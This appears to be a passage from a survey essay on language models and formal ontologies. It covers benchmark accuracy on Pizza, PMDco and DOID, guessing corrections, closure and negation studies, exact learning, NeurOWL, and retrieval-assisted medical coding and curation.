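Each question has three distractors. The program chooses contradictions first, then weakenings, and within each category it chooses the options worded most like the right answer. DeepOnto's verbaliser translates the formulas into English, and GPT-4.1 makes the English more fluent. GPT-5.4 grades the finished questions, and those averaging below 3 out of 5 are dropped from the test. The remaining DOID questions still averaged only 2.27 for relevance to medical practice.

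The result is 112 questions for Pizza, 2,491 for PMDco and 15,216 for DOID. Models had to reply with a single letter and saw no examples. The table shows their accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Pizza | PMDco | DOID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (reasoning) | 76.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (reasoning) | 62.5 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
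| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5 | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version (reasoning) | 51.8 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 46.4 | 45.7 | 54.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best on all three ontologies. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on Pizza could be due to chance, because with 112 questions each score has a standard error of about four points. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 8.0 points on Pizza but only 2.5 on DOID, perhaps because the DOID questions depend more on knowledge of diseases, which reasoning can't supply.

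### When the wrong answer is true

A distractor that weakens the right answer still follows from the ontology, although Vaidya and colleagues describe every distractor as formally incorrect. Suppose the right answer for influenza is "something that has some influenza virus as its cause". A weakening would be "something that has some virus as its cause", which is also true of every case of influenza. It counts as wrong because the question asks which option *best* describes the concept, and the more specific description is better.

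Choosing the weakening therefore does not show that a model has a false belief about influenza. The model may not know which virus is responsible, or it may know and prefer the broader wording for some other reason. The non-entailed options are not necessarily false either, because under the open world assumption the ontology does not settle whether they are true. The ontology rules out only the contradictions, which make up 1.9% of DOID's distractors.

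So accuracy on this benchmark measures whether a model can pick out the description that the ontology's editors wrote from close alternatives. This is a reasonable test, but a stricter one than asking whether the model can tell what follows from the ontology. Vaidya and colleagues published only total scores for each ontology. A breakdown by category, with how often each model chose a weakening, could show how much stricter the test is.

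The options may also reveal the right answer. For the grain boundary question, the program chose one distractor with the wrong number, one with "some" in place of "exactly two", and one with alloy crystals in place of crystals. "Exactly two" occurs in two of the four options and plain "crystal" in three, and only the right answer has both. Someone who had never heard of grain boundaries could pick it by looking for the option that has most in common with the others. This works less well in DOID, where most axioms have only one part to change. But if all three distractors are weakenings, the right answer is the most specific option.

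Replacing the concept in the question with an invented word would show how much these clues help. If models still scored 40% on descriptions of a "wumpus", 40% would be a better baseline than 25%.

### Correcting for guessing

An MNLI question has three possible answers, a question from the reasoner-checked benchmark has four, and a true-or-false question has two. The same accuracy therefore means different things on each. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. Its accuracy is then

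a = k + (1 − k)c

and solving for k gives the usual correction:

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

For GPT-4o on MNLI, GPT-4o on DOID, and Qwen2.5-72B on the true-or-false questions of Zhang and colleagues, this works out as

(0.815 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.72

(0.588 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.45

(0.684 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.37

Before the correction, 68.4% on the true-or-false questions looks better than 58.8% on DOID. Afterwards it is worse.

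GPT-4o and Qwen3.8-27B answered both the NLI tests and the reasoner-checked benchmark without reasoning first. The table shows their corrected scores in percent.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI | Pizza | PMDco | DOID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 | 60 | 57 | 56 | 39 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83 | 83 | 63 | 39 | 38 | 55 |

Both models scored higher on every NLI test than on any of the ontologies, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which tests are compared. Between MNLI and DOID, the gap is 27 points for GPT-4o and 29 for Qwen3.8-27B. Between ANLI and DOID, it is 12 and 8 points. Between ANLI and Pizza, GPT-4o's gap is only one point, well within the error on 112 questions. ANLI was designed to be hard and MNLI was not, so neither is the obvious one to compare with an ontology.

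The correction also assumes that a model either can work out the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can eliminate two of four options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts some of those guesses as answers the model worked out.

True distractors do not necessarily make the corrected scores too low. In DOID, 52.4% of the distractors are true because they are weakenings or incomparable. If GPT-4o's errors were spread evenly over the distractors, it chose a true statement 58.8 + 0.524 × 41.2 ≈ 80% of the time. Guessing would yield a true statement about 64% of the time, so the corrected score is still (0.804 − 0.643) / (1 − 0.643) ≈ 0.45. The score understates what GPT-4o knows only if it chose true distractors more often than their share of the distractors would predict. That seems likely for a model with some knowledge of diseases.

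### A matched test of one model

None of these studies gives one current model matched versions of both tests, and no one appears to have rerun OntoLAMA on generative models. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) still cites He and colleagues for subsumption inference in its review of earlier work. Li and colleagues (2024) may have come closest. They used DeepOnto's verbaliser to put candidate subsumptions into English and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, without examples, whether each was valid, but they did not compare the results with those from an NLI test.

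LLM-ORBench, a 2026 benchmark by Loesch, Jakhar and colleagues, has true-or-false and open-ended questions based on facts verified by a reasoner. Vaidya and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how the false statements were produced. Without this, readers can't tell whether a "false" statement contradicts the ontology or is merely missing from it.

A matched test would be fairly easy to build because the reasoner's categories correspond to NLI labels. If the premise is "The patient has influenza", the right description of influenza, its weakenings and the incomparable descriptions all become entailments. Contradictions remain contradictions, and descriptions that the ontology neither implies nor rules out become neutral. Weakenings would then count as correct, as they should. DOID has too few contradictions for a three-way test, so it would be simpler to use two answers, "follows"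 and "does not follow", in equal numbers.

The everyday questions would need hypotheses that are too broad or too narrow in the same ways as those in the medical questions. Several people would label each everyday question, several doctors would label each medical question, and the experimenters would drop any question whose labelers disagreed. With 2,000 questions of each kind and accuracy around 80%, the standard error of the gap in accuracy would be about 1.3 percentage points.

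Repeating each question with the necessary facts in the premise would separate missing knowledge from failed inference, as with the SNOMED CT conclusions. Adding the facts may make little difference on some medical questions, because models have already learned a good deal of biomedicine. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance.

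## What do the results imply for using a language model as a source of knowledge?

A language model can suggest much of what belongs in an ontology, but its answers lack the guarantees that an ontology and a reasoner provide. Its answers can contradict each other, and users usually can't trace them to a source. The systems that work best give the model access to the ontology, let it propose terms and axioms, and have an expert decide which to accept.

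### What a formal knowledge base provides

LAMA measured how many facts a model could recall, but a knowledge base is more than a store of facts. An ontology with a reasoner has five useful properties:

- *Closure under logical consequence.* If the axioms make every testa a seed coat and every seed coat a seed, then the answer to "Is every testa a seed?" is also yes.
- *Consistency.* A reasoner can detect contradictory axioms before anyone relies on them.
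- *A distinction between false and unknown.* If the axioms don't settle a question, it stays open.
- *Provenance.* A user can trace each conclusion to the axioms behind it, and often to the publication an editor relied on.
- *Controlled revision.* Deleting an axiom removes only the conclusions that depended on it, and dated releases show what has changed.

An ontology can have all five properties and still be wrong, like the one that makes every seed coat a seed.

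### Closure

An experimenter can test closure by asking a model about two links and then about the conclusion that follows from them. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet. BERT did fairly well on a similar test. According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), Lin and Ng found in 2022 that when a classifier using BERT's vectors got both links right, it also got the conclusion right about 80% of the time.

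Small error rates add up over a long chain. Suppose a hierarchy has five steps and a model is right about each with an independent probability of 0.93, close to Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on the class relations in OntoURL. The probability that it gets the whole chain right is

0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70

Real errors are rarely independent. The share of chains that are entirely right can range from 65%, if the errors are spread out as much as possible, to 93%, if they all fall on the same chains.

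In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) measured how often a model answers a whole chain of taxonomy questions correctly. For example, they named a plant species and asked for its group at each higher level of the taxonomy, with four options per question. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every answer right in 64.2% of the plant chains. The plant taxonomy has six levels including the species, so each chain has five questions. If the answers were independent, an accuracy of about 91.5% per question would give the same result.

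GPT-4o got 96.7% of the plant chains and 98.8% of the bird chains right, so a strong model can be reliable along whole chains in a well-known taxonomy. But it got only 42.3% of the chains for man-made objects right, which Tan and colleagues took from WordNet. One possible reason is that such objects have no standard scientific classification, so the expected answers are harder to guess.

A model can also pass a closure test by agreeing with everything. Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi, in *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs* (2024), asked five models about the 106 stated and inferred axioms of five small ontologies. They counted an inconsistency whenever a model did not accept an axiom that followed from others it had accepted. They found only 11 inconsistencies in 530 answers, and none came from GPT-3.5. Llama 2 7B had one, but it had accepted 104 of the 106 axioms. When Magnini and colleagues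 asked it about every pair of named concepts in each ontology, only 18% to 24% of the pairs it accepted were right.

Magnini and colleagues mention a simple repair, which is to accept whatever follows from the statements the model has accepted. This guarantees closure but also spreads mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly places C under D, where C has 1,000 concepts below it and D has 10 above it. After the repair, this one mistake could become as many as 1,001 × 11 = 11,011 false subsumptions.

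A 2026 study measured closure from a model's probabilities instead of its answers. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested base models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They estimated from each model's predictions how likely a word was to be an acceptable continuation. If p₁ is this estimate for "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" and p₂ the estimate for "mammal", then the rule "if it is a dog, it is a mammal" holds with probability

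1 − p₁(1 − p₂)

A model passed if this was higher than 0.75, its value when both estimates are 0.5. The smallest Gemma model, with 270 million parameters, passed on 79.7% of the examples, while the one with 12 billion passed on only 45.2%. Larger Llama and Qwen models also tended to score lower than smaller ones.

The formula helps explain this surprising result. A model that finds both words unlikely, with estimates of 0.1, scores 0.91 and passes. One that gives "dog" 0.9 and "mammal" 0.6 scores 0.64 and fails, although it favours both true statements. Richardson and colleagues found that larger Gemma models increasingly preferred the specific word to the broad one, and they warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. People also write "A golden retriever is a dog" more often than "A golden retriever is a mammal", so the scores partly reflect how people choose words. They are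 weak evidence of how a chat model would answer a direct question.

### Negation and rewording

Richardson and colleagues also tested negation. Exactly one of "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog" should be acceptable, but even the best model did better than chance on only 23.1% of such pairs. Some of the failures may be harmless, because the negated wording can begin an acceptable sentence, such as "A golden retriever is not a dog for a small flat."

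Current chat models have trouble with negation too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary questions, then asked them again with "not" or a similar expression inserted. A model that correctly answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should not repeat it for "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions they had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer about 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

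Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues trace this to how the four open models they examined handle negation. These models suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris", but the suppression can be too weak. However, people seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. The results therefore don't show that models would make as many errors with natural negations, such as "A fish is not a mammal".

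Contradictions can also be exposed without negation. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compares models' answers to a statement and to its complement when they simulate people's opinions. For every model, the conflict between these answers was larger than the difference between its answers to two paraphrases. Still, when the prompt contained evidence, the Qwen model was exactly consistent on 215 of 288 pairs and the Llama model on 210. Explicit negation increased the conflict for these two models but reduced it for Gemma, so difficulty with the word "not" can't fully explain the conflict.

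Neither of these studies used is-a questions. Direction also matters in class hierarchies, since every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that models represent the step from a narrow word to a broader one better than the reverse step.

If a model gets some directions wrong, a hierarchy built from its answers may contain cycles. If dogs are canines, canines are pets and pets are dogs, then the three concepts must have the same instances. *End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models* (2024) found 97 such cycles in a generated hierarchy of Wikipedia categories with 10,414 links. A program eliminated all of them by removing 26 links. Contradictions of this kind are therefore rare and easy to repair, but the program chose the links whose removal broke the most cycles and could not determine which links were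 false.

### Unknown answers, sources and updates

Sun and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how often they answer "I don't know" when a prompt offers that option. Models also make up codes for concepts when they haven't learned the real ones.

Even a model that reliably answered "I don't know" when it lacked information would not separate known from unknown in the same way as an ontology. It might correctly answer that paella can contain chorizo, although the ontology's axioms don't determine the answer. To reproduce the ontology's "unknown", the model would need information about which axioms the editors had left out.

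It is hard to trace where a model's knowledge comes from because developers rarely publish the training data. *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records* points out that hospitals therefore can't verify how well the data cover clinical practice. A model can cite publications, but someone has to read them. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* describes how editors of the ontology, which classifies types of cells, use a model to draft definitions with references, then check the references and delete unsupported claims. The article also cites evidence that people with less expertise are more likely to accept a wrong definition, so the reliability of this check depends partly on the reviewer's expertise.

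Language models make some errors in medical coding because their knowledge isn't revised in a controlled way. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label terms in hospital discharge summaries with SNOMED CT codes. Some of the invalid codes the models gave were retired SNOMED CT codes, and others came from a different edition, such as the British one instead of the American. A hospital can load a single release into its database, but a language model learns from text that mixes many releases.

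### Learning an ontology by questioning a model

If a model answers questions about a subject accurately, one could try to build an ontology from its answers. The theory of *exact learning* describes what this would take. A learner puts two kinds of question to a teacher who knows the target ontology. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether the ontology entails a particular subsumption. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a complete draft and asks whether it is equivalent to the target. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a subsumption that only one of the two entails.

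*Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies* (Konev, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) proved that the number of questions needed to learn an ontology depends on the logic. For some simple description logics, the number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For EL, a logic common in biomedical ontologies, no method can guarantee polynomial growth. The paper also showed that where learning is feasible, neither kind of question is enough by itself.

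A language model is a poor substitute for the ideal teacher. It sometimes answers membership queries wrongly, and the proofs assume a teacher who is always right. Equivalence queries are even harder, because the model would have to find an error or omission anywhere in a large draft.

The simplest approach is to ask about every pair of named concepts, but in a large ontology almost all pairs are false. The 2022 release of GO that He and colleagues used has 43,303 concepts, which make 43,303 × 43,302 ≈ 1.88 billion ordered pairs. The OntoLAMA data contain about 483,000 true subsumptions from it. Suppose a model accepts 98% of the true pairs and rejects 98% of the false ones, about as well as RoBERTa-large did after full training. It would accept about 473,000 true pairs and 37.5 million false ones, so its precision would be

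0.473 / (0.473 + 37.5) ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. On OntoLAMA, where half the pairs are true, the same model would have a precision of 98%.

This calculation shows the effect of base rates and doesn't forecast how well a model would do. Most random pairs from GO consist of terms that have little to do with each other, so they are easier to reject than OntoLAMA's negatives, many of which are pairs of siblings. But for half of the pairs a model accepts to be true, it could accept only about one false pair in 4,000. At that rate, it would accept about twelve of the roughly 48,000 false pairs in OntoLAMA's GO test set.

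Magnini and colleagues observed a milder version of this problem. When they asked about every pair of names in their five ontologies, GPT-3.5 found 91% to 100% of the true subsumptions, but only 28% to 44% of the pairs it accepted were true. True pairs make up a much larger share of all pairs in ontologies this small than in GO.

It is therefore better to choose the pairs first. If a search program reduced the possible parents of a concept to ten and one of them was right, the same 98% accuracy would give a precision of

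0.98 / (0.98 + 9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.84

*Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* (2023) avoids most false pairs in another way. Its program starts from one concept, prompts the model to list narrower concepts and then to verify each one, and repeats the procedure with the new concepts. The method is fully automatic, but its developers don't claim that full automation is the right way to build ontologies in practice.

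### Models that propose axioms

Ontology editors more often need to fill gaps than to start from nothing. Chen, He and colleagues (2023) explain in *Contextual Semantic Embeddings for Ontology Subsumption Prediction* that a reasoner can't do this by itself because editors state too little logic for it to derive most of the plausible subsumptions they have missed. Class names often help when the axioms are insufficient. For example, anyone who reads English can guess that "soy milk" is a kind of "soybean food". Chen and colleagues trained BERT to recognise such pairs.

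Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeurOWL*, combine a reasoner with a language model. A capable model can often tell that a proof lacks an axiom, but NeurOWL also has to find the missing one. Given a possible subsumption A ⊑ B, it works as follows:

1. A reasoner checks whether the ontology already entails A ⊑ B. If it does, NeurOWL returns the proof.
2. Otherwise, NeurOWL looks up the concepts directly below B and directly above A. A search model ranks them, and the language model judges whether A belongs under one of B's children, or one of A's parents under B.
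3. If that fails, NeurOWL searches the whole ontology for a concept that could link A and B. As a last resort, it asks the language model about A ⊑ B directly.

Suppose an ontology is missing the axiom that every pet cat is a cat, and someone asks whether every pet cat is an animal. The reasoner can't derive this. But the ontology places Cat below Animal, and the language model accepts that a pet cat is a cat. NeurOWL answers yes and returns the missing axiom with the existing axioms that lead from Cat to Animal, so an editor can see exactly what the model contributed.

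To test the system, Yang and colleagues randomly removed 5% of the axioms from each of three ontologies and asked about subsumptions that no longer followed. Half of the test pairs were true, and the false ones were either random or hard, meaning the wrong concept was close to the right one in the hierarchy. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. "Search model" is a trained system that represents concepts as points in space, and "language model" is Qwen3.5-9B judging each subsumption directly.

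| Ontology and false pairs | Search model | Language model | NeurOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT, random | 0.942 | 0.773 | 0.968 |
| SNOMED CT, hard | 0.726 | 0.733 | 0.862 |
| FoodOn, random | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.960 |
| FoodOn, hard | 0.680 | 0.788 | 0.845 |
| GO-Plus, random | 0.963 | 0.623 | 0.834 |
| GO-Plus, hard | 0.727 | 0.604 | 0.766 |

NeurOWL, which uses Qwen, did better than Qwen alone in every case. In one SNOMED CT question about a valve, Qwen rejected the subsumption when asked directly. NeurOWL found a parent concept whose name mentions the lacrimal canaliculus, a small tear duct, and given this, Qwen accepted the subsumption. But similar names can also cause errors, such as the confusion of two fishes of the mackerel family in another case.

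The model's explanations are less reliable than its verdicts. NeurOWL scored 0.662 on SNOMED CT with random false pairs under a stricter measure that also requires every proposed linking concept to be correct. For subsumptions with a complex concept ∃r.C on the right, the best result was only 0.184. The balanced test also makes precision look higher than it would be in a real search for missing axioms, where most candidates are false.

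Finding the right broader concept in a different ontology is harder still. *AgentMap* (2026), in which a language model explores the other ontology's hierarchy step by step, found it in 28% to 56% of cases in four tests. The BERT method of Chen and colleagues found it in 5% to 34%. These rates are high enough for useful suggestions but too low for automatic merging.

The European Bioinformatics Institute already uses models in this way to extend EFO. *AI semantics for biomedical data integration* (McLaughlin, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that handle requests for new terms. One searches the literature for evidence, another writes the term's definition and chooses its parent term, and both can look up existing terms in a database of ontologies. Human curators approved 97 of the resulting terms for the May 2026 release.

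McLaughlin and colleagues also asked three expert curators and the agents to import the same 104 terms and create the same five new disease classes. The agents took 42 to 61 minutes and the curators 78 to 175, though the curators' time included quality checks that the agents' work would still need. The agents wrote the most complete definitions, while the curators added more links to other databases. One request was for "bronze diabetes", an outdated name for haemochromatosis, which EFO already contained. Only one curator noticed this, and the other two and the agents created a duplicate. Overall, the agents differed from the curators about as much as the curators differed from each other.

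### Retrieval from the ontology

Retrieval means looking up likely concepts in the ontology and adding them to the prompt, so that the model can choose from real entries. This nearly eliminates nonexistent codes. The table shows results from Born and colleagues in percent. "Overlap" is the amount of text that both the model and the reference labelled with a concept, divided by the amount that either labelled, averaged over concepts.

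| Model | Nonexistent codes, from memory | Nonexistent codes, with retrieval | Overlap, from memory | Overlap, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6 | 0 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 0.003 | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8 | 0.003 | 4.8 | 14.1 |

Retrieval improved the overlap, but it remained low. KIRI, an open-source program that works from a dictionary and had training examples from the same data, reached 50.5%.

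The models may be able to do better than these results suggest. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used its software to add labels to the test set. They acknowledge that this favours their own system, and say their main interest was in the invented codes. They also did not try to optimise the search, and retrieved only five candidates for each term, so the model couldn't choose the right concept if it wasn't among them.

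Retrieval worked much better on a simpler task. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on choosing codes for 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, using a classification for family doctors that has only about 1,300 categories. Answering from memory, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.43. With search results in the prompt, its score rose by between 0.27 and 0.31, depending on how many results it saw.

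Even so, GPT-4o stayed below 0.80, the score for always taking the first search result without using a language model. Most of the performance evidently came from the search engine. Still, 28 of the 33 models beat the first search result, and the best reached 0.87. When de Almeida and colleagues counted only the expressions for which the search had found a suitable code, the best score rose to 0.89, so better retrieval would help a little more.

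### The case for relying on a model

Language models can supply facts that no ontology records. The GWAS Catalog, a database of studies that link genes to traits, uses terms from EFO and related ontologies to describe what each study measured. By August 2026, it had labelled 4,494 studies with the general term "blood metabolite level" because many specific substances had no term of their own. As McLaughlin and colleagues point out, a study of cholesterol sulfate with this label has no connection in the database to cholesterol metabolism. A reasoner can't restore that connection, but a language model could do so by reading the study's title. EFO also had only one term for the lung disease bronchiectasis. The agents found a publication that distinguishes eight types, and they drafted a term for each.

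Ontologies also contain errors and omissions, so when a model disagrees with an ontology, the model isn't always wrong. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check samples of the pairs that their test counted as false. In the hard sets, it marked more than 5% as valid or uncertain. Some of these may be Claude's mistakes, but others are probably true subsumptions that the ontologies' editors never added.

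Models should not be compared with a perfect human curator either, because people also make coding errors. De Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which only about half of the codes that 23 clinicians entered for simulated patient cases were appropriate.

Many uses don't require closure or consistency. Someone searching for a term only needs the right one to appear near the top of the list. When McLaughlin and colleagues searched a database of 280 ontologies for "CABG", an abbreviation for coronary artery bypass graft, the old search by spelling returned an unrelated entry whose code contained those letters. A search based on a language model's vectors found the operation. It also found the English term "vaccination" when given the Greek, Korean and Catalan words for it.

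The same kind of search can match traits of mice to the corresponding human ones. Depending on the model, the match that human curators had chosen came first in 70% to 83% of cases and was among the top ten in more than 91%. A curator who picks from such a list can dismiss a wrong suggestion in a few seconds.
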